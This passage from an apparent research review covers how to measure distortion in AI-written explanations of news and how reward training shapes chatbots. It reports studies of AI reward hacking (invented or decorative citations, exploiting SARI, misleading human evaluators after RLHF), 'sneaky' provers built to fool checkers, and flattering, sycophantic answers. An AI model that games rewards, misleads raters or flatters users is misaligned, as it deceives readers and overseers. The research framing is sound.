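Neither measure accounts for how an answer arranges its claims. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a test for this problem. A language model used plots from television series and books to write texts that keep the individual claims correct but distort the overall story. A news summary could do the same with "Asthma was sending many children to hospital. The city began charging older cars. Emergency visits fell." *SoK* treats this as a limit of formal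 methods, because readers infer more from a sound claim than it strictly implies.

### Checks made for simplified text

Simplified texts go wrong in characteristic ways. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorted the changes into three types, shown here with examples from the asthma story:

| Type | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Visits fell after the charge began. | Visits fell after the charge began because parents drove less. |
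| Deletion | Visits fell in one city. | Visits fell. |
| Substitution | Visits fell by 12%. | Visits fell by 21%. |

They also rated how serious each change was. Three people compared each original sentence with its simplified version and decided whether the main idea was still there. Some of the sentences came from Newsela, a collection of news stories that professional editors had rewritten for weaker readers. The table shows the results for Newsela's simplest reading level.

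| Type | None or trivial | Main idea kept | Main idea lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 68% | 20% | 11% |
| Deletion | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| Substitution | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Even professional editors' sentences often lost the main idea of the original. The 43% figure probably overstates how much readers lost, because a program paired the sentences, and a fact missing from one may appear in the next. The more an editor cut, the worse the deletions tended to be. Sentences that lost their main idea were on average 50% shorter than the originals, compared with 35% for those with milder deletions.

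Deleting even a few words can be a serious error. One simplified text dropped the words "in the Modified Version" from a rule about adding text to a document's cover. Without them, the rule seemed to allow additions to the original version as well.

Coders can check directly for lost qualifications, as Peters and Chin-Yee did for scope and tense in research summaries. For a news story, a coder would list the words that limit where, when, for whom or how firmly each finding holds, then check whether they remain in the explanation. This is slow but needs no special software.

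Ordinary readers can't do this check, because they don't know what the original meant. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) showed summaries of computer science papers to people from other technical fields. In 73 of 92 comparisons, these readers found GPT-4o mini's simplified version easier to understand than the original. But where one original said that the notion of a correct translation "is not intuitively clear", the model wrote that the idea "is not easy to understand". The original meant that it was unclear what should count as correct, not that the idea was difficult.

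### Scores for similarity, and questions and answers

The cheapest automatic measures count the words that two texts share, and they can favour a distortion. Take the sentence "In one city, a charge on older cars may have led to fewer trips to hospital for children with asthma." Here are two simplified versions:

- "A charge on older cars led to fewer trips to hospital for children with asthma."
- "Fewer young people with asthma needed hospital care, perhaps because one city made drivers of old cars pay."

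The first version scores 100% because all 15 of its words occur in the original, but it leaves out the place and the doubt. The second keeps both but scores only 39%, because just seven of its 18 words occur in the original.

Im and Färber ran into a similar problem. They had computer scientists edit the simplified summaries and told them to preserve the strength and scope of every claim. GPT-4o mini's versions scored 0.95 and the experts' versions 0.35 on a common measure of wording shared with the originals, which runs from 0 to 1. The researchers point out that this shows only how closely the model kept to the original wording. A developer who used such a score as a reward in training would teach a model to copy.

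Other checks turn a claim in the summary, such as "visits fell by 12%", into a question, such as "By how much did visits fall?" A model answers the question from the source and compares that answer with the claim. This catches a wrong number even if the wording has changed. Questions drawn from the summary can't reveal what it leaves out, so to find omissions the model has to draw questions from the source, such as "What else could explain the fall?" Min and colleagues tried a question-based check but got better results by asking a model directly whether each claim was true, because they couldn't control which questions the model came up with.

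Researchers can test the measures themselves by damaging a text on purpose and seeing whether the score drops. *APPLS* (Guo, August and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 measures for plain-language summaries this way, using 11 kinds of change, such as deleting sentences, shuffling them, altering numbers and replacing verbs with their opposites. No measure responded properly to all four qualities tested: coverage of the essential information, simplicity, logical order and faithfulness. Asking GPT-4 for a rating worked for every quality except logical order. Most of the older measures failed to detect simplicity. Their scores fell whether a text became simpler or more complex, so they were detecting only that the words had changed.

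SARI, which was designed for simplification, was the only older score that responded consistently to simpler text. Yet in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), it was among the measures that agreed least with human judgements of simplicity and accuracy. These results are compatible because Guo and colleagues gradually swapped sentences for simpler ones, while the 2025 study compared rewrites by different systems. A score can rise as one text gets simpler without helping to choose between two good rewrites.

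*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tests six measures of factual consistency by rewording summaries without changing their meaning. A reliable measure should give both versions the same score.

Using many measures at once helps less than it seems to. Githinji and colleagues compared 21 of them and found that many were nearly interchangeable. Two measures of shared wording correlated at 0.9 or higher with a more sophisticated measure of similar meaning, so high scores on all three are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

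### How well automatic judges agree with people

When a language model labels the claims, its labels also need checking. In the browser study, GPT-5.5 matched the human labels for 94% of the sampled sentences, but two people who independently labelled 269 of those sentences agreed on only 87%. The model's rate is higher partly because its labels were compared with the human labels after the two people had settled their disagreements.

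The 94% is also less impressive than it seems, because most of the sentences were supported. A judge that labelled every sentence "supported" without reading the article would have agreed with the human labels about 81% of the time. Xia and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.91, which combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Easy cases are less able to inflate this score.

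The 2025 study of Claimify tested a model on a narrower task, judging whether an extracted claim follows from its source sentence. The model disagreed with the researchers on five of 80 claims. It wrongly rejected two and wrongly accepted three, including claims that relied on outside knowledge or an invalid inference.

The direction of a judge's errors matters. When Min and colleagues automated their score, ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The smaller model's mistakes went both ways and largely cancelled out, so its average scores were closer to the human ones. The smaller model would therefore be better for ranking chatbots, but ChatGPT would be better for telling a reader whether a particular sentence is true.

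Judges are most reliable when the claim is arithmetic. *SoK* describes a system called VeriFin, which compares financial claims with companies' filed figures and uses a logic program to verify them. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

In both comparisons with people, the researchers or their annotators supplied the human labels, not specialists in each subject. Some sentences may have no correct label. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) adds a category for sentences that nobody can label with confidence, for example because they merge separate facts or have lost their context.

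### Explanations that no source contains

Good explanations for laypeople often add background that isn't in the news story, such as the fact that asthma narrows the airways. If nothing in the story supports or contradicts this, the standard check labels it unverifiable, just like an invented claim, so a chatbot that explained nothing would score higher.

One remedy is to sort the sentences before checking them. The checker compares sentences that report the story with the story itself, and sentences that explain it with a reference work, such as a medical textbook. The sorting needs care because a specific claim can sound like general background. "A mild winter can reduce asthma attacks" is a general statement that a textbook might confirm, but "The winter was mild" is a claim about one city in one year, and the checker would need weather records.

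The checker also has to decide what counts as part of the source. The browser study counted 19 sentences in its sample as unverifiable because their information came from elsewhere on the web page, such as the title of an embedded video, though a reader with the page open would be unlikely to call these errors.

### When sources disagree or are wrong

A chatbot that searches the web usually has several sources, and they may conflict. Suppose it writes, "Emergency visits fall when cities charge older cars," but it has studies from two cities and only one supports the claim. A checker that looks for one matching passage may find the supporting study and label the claim supported. If it had found the other study first, it might have labeled the claim contradicted. The checker therefore has to look for evidence against a claim even after finding evidence for it.

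The check should also keep a separate label for each source. The sentence "Visits fell in one city, but a study in another found no clear change" contains no conflict, because each half has its own source. An answer that reports only one of the studies would then lose marks for coverage. Counting sources doesn't solve this, because five articles based on the same press release amount to one source.

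If a source is wrong, checking an explanation against it rewards the chatbot for repeating the error. For example, if the source misprints 12% as 21%, a chatbot that corrects the figure loses marks. Checking whether the explanation is accurate requires another source, preferably the original study.

Some errors in a source can be found because the source contradicts itself. If an article says that visits fell by 21%, from 50 to 44, a program can calculate that the drop was 12%. Min and colleagues found a similar inconsistency on Wikipedia. A table listed one award for the director of the film *Kick*, while the text claimed several and cited a news article that didn't support this. Perplexity had repeated the claim in the text. A checker that finds such a conflict should pass it to a person, because the page alone doesn't show which version is right.

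### Comparing what readers conclude

All these methods assess the text. Researchers can instead test its effect on readers by randomly giving some people the full story and others the summary, then asking everyone the same questions. This tests for distortion directly, because distortion depends on what readers conclude. Google's trial of simplified texts had a similar design, but it counted correct answers and didn't measure whether readers drew conclusions that went beyond the text.

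For the asthma story, the most important question is "Did the charge cause the fall?" Suppose 200 people read each version, with these invented results:

| Version | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Full story | 30% |
| Summary with three supported claims | 70% |
| Summary that mentions the doubts | 33% |

The summary that scored 100% for support misled an extra 40% of its readers, give or take about nine percentage points. Finding this did not require listing claims or choosing weights.

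The other summary's three-point difference has the same margin of error, so that summary could still be up to 12 points worse than the full story. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 1,800 readers for each version. That is practical for testing a new model on a few stories, but not for checking daily answers.

The full story isn't a perfect standard either. In this example, 30% of its readers also drew a conclusion it doesn't support, perhaps because they stopped reading before the paragraph about the study's limits. A clear summary could mislead fewer readers than the article, so researchers should compare both groups' conclusions with each other and with what a careful specialist would conclude.

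Using language models in place of the readers would make the test nearly free, but in the study of medical spin, flattering wording swayed the models more than it had swayed cancer specialists. Until someone compares models with laypeople on the same summaries, the models' answers are a poor guide to what the public would conclude.

| Method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim check by people | About $4 per short biography in 2023 | Omissions and misleading arrangement |
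| Claim-by-claim check by a model | Little per answer, plus human labels to test the model | The same, and some unsupported claims |
| Weighted coverage | Someone has to list and weigh the claims in each story | What readers infer from the claims that remain |
| Similarity scores | Almost nothing | Small words that change the meaning |
| Coding for scope and tense | Trained coders | Wrong facts that are worded carefully |
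| Comparing readers | Hundreds or thousands of readers per story | Errors that no question asks about |

Tests on readers can show how far to trust automatic scores. Researchers could take a hundred news stories, test several summaries of each on readers, and see which automatic score best predicts the false conclusions readers draw. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) also proposes judging summaries from the reader's perspective. A score that predicted readers' false conclusions about news well would be far more useful to developers than one that only agrees with annotators about single sentences.

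## Training chatbots to explain well

Once developers can score an explanation, they can train a chatbot to raise the score. But training won't improve a quality that the score ignores, and may make it worse.

### How training on preferences works

Developers often start from people's preferences, because most people can say which of two answers they like better, even if they can't explain why. The training has three steps:

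1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.

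In the second step, a common formula links the scores to people's choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 95% if A is three points ahead. The scores therefore reflect how often people prefer an answer, but not why they prefer it.

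In the third step, developers usually penalise the chatbot for answering too differently from how it did before the step began, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people compared. In one popular version, the chatbot writes several answers to the same question, and the program makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

A chatbot can also learn to score well without getting better at what its developers wanted, a problem researchers call reward hacking. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives invented citations as an example. People have to check the sources to tell whether an answer is really sourced or only looks that way, and preference training usually skips that laborious step.

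### What lay raters and experts miss

Suppose two chatbot answers about the invented asthma story go to a layperson for comparison:

- **Answer A:** "A charge on older cars cut children's asthma emergencies by 12%."
- **Answer B:** "After one city began charging older cars, children's emergency visits for asthma fell by 12%, but the charge may not be the reason."

A rater who hasn't read the story sees a short, definite sentence and a longer one that seems to avoid the question. Many would pick the short one, A. If thousands of raters make similar choices, the reward model learns to score answers without qualifications higher, and the chatbot learns to leave qualifications out, even though nobody involved wants false certainty.

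Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. A rater who supports the charge therefore has a second reason to pick A.

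A specialist would notice immediately that A claims too much. But specialists are poor judges of what laypeople can follow, because they know the technical terms too well to notice them. The computer scientists who edited GPT-4o mini's summaries for Im and Färber sometimes restored such terms, as when one changed "details about how verbs are used" back to "verb subcategorization information". The 47 edited summaries had a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 13.0, compared with 12.1 for the model's versions. The editors had good reasons to restore exact terms, but nobody tested whether readers from other fields could follow the edited summaries.

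Automatic rewards, like lay raters, can miss factual errors. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a reward that ignored medical correctness made a small model's explanations longer and better organised. The researchers noticed no harm in a small, informal evaluation. But people tend to trust longer explanations more, so this kind of training could make a model's mistakes more convincing even if it doesn't make them more frequent.

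### Putting a price on errors

A developer can combine the two kinds of judgement by letting laypeople rate clarity and specialists rate errors:

reward = clarity − λ × error

λ (lambda) is the weight given to errors. Suppose answer A has a clarity of 8 and an error score of 3, while answer B has a clarity of 7 and no errors. A's reward is 8 − 3λ, and B's is 7. If λ is 0, only the lay votes count and A wins. They tie when λ is 1/3, and B wins at any higher value.

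Making λ very large is risky because error scores contain mistakes too. Suppose answer C adds a sentence to B explaining that asthma narrows the airways. Lay raters give C a clarity of 9, but the checker mistakenly gives it an error score of 1 because the news story doesn't mention airways. C's reward is 9 − λ, so B earns a higher reward once λ exceeds 2. A chatbot trained with such a high λ would learn to leave out useful background.

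The right value of λ also depends on the scoring scales. If specialists scored errors out of 100 instead of 10, λ would have to be a tenth as large to have the same effect. Google subtracted its error score from its readability score, which amounts to a λ of 1, but it is hard to judge how strict that was without knowing the scales.

A single error score also depends on a second, hidden set of weights, because someone has to decide which kinds of error matter more. For example, a score of 3 might come from leaving out one doubt about the cause or from rounding three figures badly.

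In practice, the developer chooses all these numbers. Lay raters can't choose λ sensibly, because they can't see the errors it applies to, and a company that wants users to enjoy its answers may be tempted to keep λ low. Developers could set the weights better by testing a sample of answers on readers to see which errors lead to false conclusions. They would still have to judge how much each false conclusion matters, because a false belief about a medicine does more harm than one about a football transfer. Developers could at least publish their weights, as some already publish their rules for disputed subjects.

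Some researchers avoid a fixed trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) sets its weights so that an answer that misstates the model's confidence can never outscore one that states it faithfully. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that a simple penalty for false claims encourages reward hacking in long answers. It phases in its penalty as an answer's score on the medical task rises from 0.75 to 0.95.

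### Does preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) suggested that preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could teach models to mislead people. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. The rewards imitated human judgement. For the stories, the researchers tried one reward model based on general preferences between chatbots' answers and one based on people's judgements of similar arguments.

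Human evaluators then judged the outputs. They had three minutes for each answer about a story, with the text in front of them, or ten minutes for each program.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
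| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. When it argued for a wrong answer, the trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Models trained to be actually correct misled people far less often.

Later work has cast doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and repeated one of the experiments for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found two serious problems in the story task:

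- The reward model scored arguments without seeing the story, so it could reward only what sounded plausible.
- The program cut the stories so short that, for about 86% to 88% of the questions, the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer.

When they fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer model but restored the problems, accuracy stayed close to chance, and reward hacking still didn't appear. The original result therefore seems fragile.

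Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version with the general reward and didn't repeat the tests on people. They also accept the general worry and say production systems trained on users' feedback have learned to mislead. The figures from 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary preference training misleads people, but they don't show that this training is safe.

The faulty setup is still relevant to news, because a lay rater who compares two summaries without reading the article is in the same position as a reward model that isn't given it. Developers should give the article to both the raters and the reward model. Reading it won't teach raters why an observational study doesn't establish cause, but it would help them catch a wrong number or a missing city.

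### Training answers to be easy to check

Another approach is to train a chatbot to write answers whose mistakes are easy to spot. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution got slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

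The researchers then trained models in three roles:

- A helpful writer earns reward for correct solutions that convince a checker.
- A "sneaky" writer earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the checker.
- The checker, a much smaller model, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful writer's solutions, although only the small checker had taken part in the training. The sneaky writer's solutions became harder for people to catch, but this result comes from a pilot test that the researchers think may be flawed.

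The method worked when the checker was much smaller than the writer and its initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. With a ten-thousandth, later training became unstable. When the two were the same size, people found the solutions hard to judge. If something similar holds for news, a model that stands in for a lay reader shouldn't be too weak or too expert.

After training to make its solutions easier to check, the helpful writer solved more problems than before, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026) give the two rates as 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

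Kim and Lee then tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution so that a checker can follow it, without changing the answer. They compared this with their own version of the older method on school maths problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
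| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Older method, one model doing both | 22.3% |

The division hardly reduced accuracy. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the older method had no separate space to work through the problem before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have limited its performance. They also didn't test the solutions on people, though the translated ones generally looked shorter and better structured.

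A chatbot could divide its work on news in the same way, first working out what the sources support and then putting that into plain words. Checking that the second step doesn't change the conclusion is harder than in maths, where a program can compare two final answers. In the asthma story, the program would have to detect that "the charge may have reduced visits" has become "the charge reduced visits". A faithful translator also preserves the solver's mistakes, and the maths solver was wrong 43% of the time.

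### Rewarding the reader's forecast

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases the reward on what readers conclude. A model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then gets a related question and uses the paragraph to estimate the probability of each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

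This formula encourages the model to convey the right amount of confidence. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time, and readers adopt whatever confidence the text conveys. The average reward for each level of confidence is:

| Confidence the text conveys | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.61 |
| 95% | −0.93 |

The average reward is highest when the text conveys exactly 70%. Conveying 95% earns a high reward if the claim is true but a very low one if it is false, and conveying 50% avoids very low rewards but still earns less on average than conveying 70%. A chatbot therefore can't raise its reward by hedging every claim. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

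Having people read every paragraph would have made training too slow, so Band and colleagues trained a model to predict readers' forecasts. They then tested the results on people, asking them to set aside what they already knew. These readers' forecasts were much better calibrated than those of people who read paragraphs from a model trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate or better. The model trained to write the paragraphs, Llama 2 7B, was small even by the standards of the time.

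The texts themselves would make poor news explanations, and few people would enjoy reading them. The model's paragraph about the racing car designer Rory Byrne gives "75% confidence" for the claim that he had worked for certain Formula 1 teams, and two more percentages for other claims. It also includes the words "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", though he was born in South Africa. Band and colleagues attribute an unexpected gain in accuracy to their models making less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

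To use this reward for news, developers need questions with known answers. Nobody knows whether the charge caused the fall in asthma visits, so developers can't use that question. They can use "Does the study show that the charge caused the fall?" because the answer is no. Asking about the evidence would let developers train chatbots on unresolved issues without having to settle them.

Several later methods also reward well-judged confidence, because rewarding correctness alone encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one from 2025 in which the model gives an answer and a probability, and the reward includes a proper scoring rule. *LoVeC* (2025) applies the idea to long texts. The model attaches a confidence score to each sentence and is penalized more for being confidently wrong than for being unsure.

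Such training can be unstable. In the 2026 work on faithful uncertainty, standard methods often made the model write gibberish, even after extensive tuning.

These methods mostly train a model to report its own confidence. Training for news has to reward accurate reporting of both the model's confidence and the strength of the evidence.

### Rewards for plain and faithful text

Recent work on simplification shows that a model can easily exploit a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) used a reward based on SARI to train a model to simplify sentences. This score compares the words a model adds, keeps and deletes with those in a person's simplified version.

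Before training, their model often failed to stop when it had finished a sentence. The unwanted extra text often raised its SARI score, because some of the additional words happened to match the human version. Training on SARI alone could have taught the model never to stop. They therefore used this formula:

reward = (SARI ÷ 100 − copying penalty) × length factor

The result can't fall below zero. The copying penalty is 0.5 if the model repeats the original sentence unchanged when the human version doesn't. The length factor is 1 until the output is more than five words longer than the human version, and then falls steeply:

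length factor = e^(−4 × extra words ÷ words in the human version)

For example, if the human version has 20 words and the model writes 30, the reward is multiplied by e^−2, which cuts it by about 86%. During training, the share of outputs that were too long fell from almost 50% to 5% or less. The copying penalty would be easier to get around, since a model would only have to change one word.

Training on English sentences raised the model's SARI score on two sets of Catalan sentences, from 47.75 to 50.41 and from 43.31 to 44.50 out of 100. These gains are small, and the model was trained to raise this same score. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues didn't test the sentences on readers, and the reward has no separate check of faithfulness.

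*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) did reward faithfulness, though for medical questions, not plain-language summaries. Its model searches medical sources, lists its evidence with citations and then answers. During training, another model estimates whether the cited passages support each claim. In effect, a pass-or-fail test replaces the weight λ. If even one claim falls below a threshold, the whole response loses its credit for a correct answer and gets a penalty.

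| Training | Correct answers | Claims without support from a cited source |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then rewarding correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then rewarding correct answers with the gate | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. It had learned to answer from memory and then attach citations that looked right. With the gate, unsupported claims almost disappeared, and accuracy didn't fall.

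A separate measure of how well the explanations matched ones that doctors considered complete rose from 58.7 to 82.6 out of 100, although the gate could have led to thin explanations, because a model that claims less has less to support. A different model did the final checking, so the gains probably don't come only from exploiting flaws in the checking model used in training.

A model could also raise its score by searching too often and citing many passages for each claim, in case one of them supported it, so Chen and colleagues added a penalty for each search.

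A similar gate could stop answer A from being rewarded for clarity, because the story doesn't support "cut". It would still allow a reward for "Visits fell by 12% after the charge began", which misleads without making an unsupported claim. To discourage answers like that, the reward also has to depend on what the answer leaves out or what readers conclude from it.

### Three ways to collect feedback

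Developers could train a chatbot to explain the news by combining lay readers with source checks, having a model apply written principles, or seeking approval from opposing sides. A chatbot could exploit each of these methods.

| Feedback | What it judges best | How a chatbot could raise its score without explaining better |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for lay readers, plus source checks | What readers learn, and whether it is supported | Cover only what the questions ask about |
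| Written principles applied by a model | Anything the principles describe clearly | Add stock phrases, such as "the study has limitations" |
| Approval from opposing sides | Whether each side's values come across fairly | Leave out facts that one side dislikes |

In the first design, each group assesses only what it can judge. Laypeople answer questions about the text instead of voting on how clear it seems, and a separate check compares the claims with the sources. A chatbot that copied the article would do well on the source check, but readers would struggle with the questions.

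The mix of questions determines whether hedging improves the score. Suppose readers get ten questions, seven that the article answers and three that it leaves open. If the text hedges everything, readers might answer "we can't tell" every time and get three right. If it states everything as fact, they can get at most seven right. To get all ten, they need a text that separates what is known from what is not. If the test had only the seven answerable questions, readers of the overconfident text could get a perfect score. Developers also need to change the questions often, or the chatbot will learn which facts the questions usually cover.

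This design is expensive, so developers will probably use models for much of the work, and the chatbot will then be rewarded for matching the models' mistakes as well as their sound judgements. *ReLay* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge plain-language summaries of medical research. Four medical annotators reviewed a subset, and the model agreed with the majority on only 60% of those summaries. The annotators often disagreed with one another too, with agreement between pairs ranging from 40% to 100%.

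Written principles are cheaper because a model can apply them to every answer, but a principle has no effect on a problem it doesn't mention. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to rate simplified texts from 1 to 5, taking readability and coherence into account. That prompt alone gives the model no reason to mark down "The charge cut visits by 12%".

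Adding "mention the study's limits" to the principle would help, but the chatbot could satisfy it by ending every answer with "more research is needed". The principle should require a limit specific to the story, such as the mild winter. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where the judging model favoured vague diagnoses because they matched many diseases. The researchers therefore compared each diagnosis with related but wrong ones from the same case and penalised it if it matched most of them. For news, a judge could check whether a caveat would fit a dozen other studies just as well.

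Before training a chatbot with a judge, developers can also test the judge on texts made worse on purpose, as researchers do with other measures. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which turns written criteria into rewards, includes instructions for worsening good medical answers, for instance by removing warnings or replacing specific advice with general statements. If deleting "in one city" from the asthma story doesn't lower the judge's score, training with that judge won't teach a chatbot to keep those words.

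A chatbot trained to win approval from both sides of a dispute could write a flattering paragraph for each, with claims that side's supporters like to hear, whether or not they are true. This could happen because each side mainly judges how well the answer puts its own case. The risk is another reason to check the facts first.

For most news, the best starting point is probably to combine lay readers with source checks, because lay votes can't reveal a missing qualification and experts can't tell what laypeople will understand. Written principles can fill gaps between the more expensive tests, and approval can help with the parts of a story that depend on values. Whatever mix they use, developers should keep some stories, readers and checks out of training. If the training score keeps rising while fresh readers draw as many false conclusions as before, the chatbot has learned to raise its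 score without explaining the news any better.
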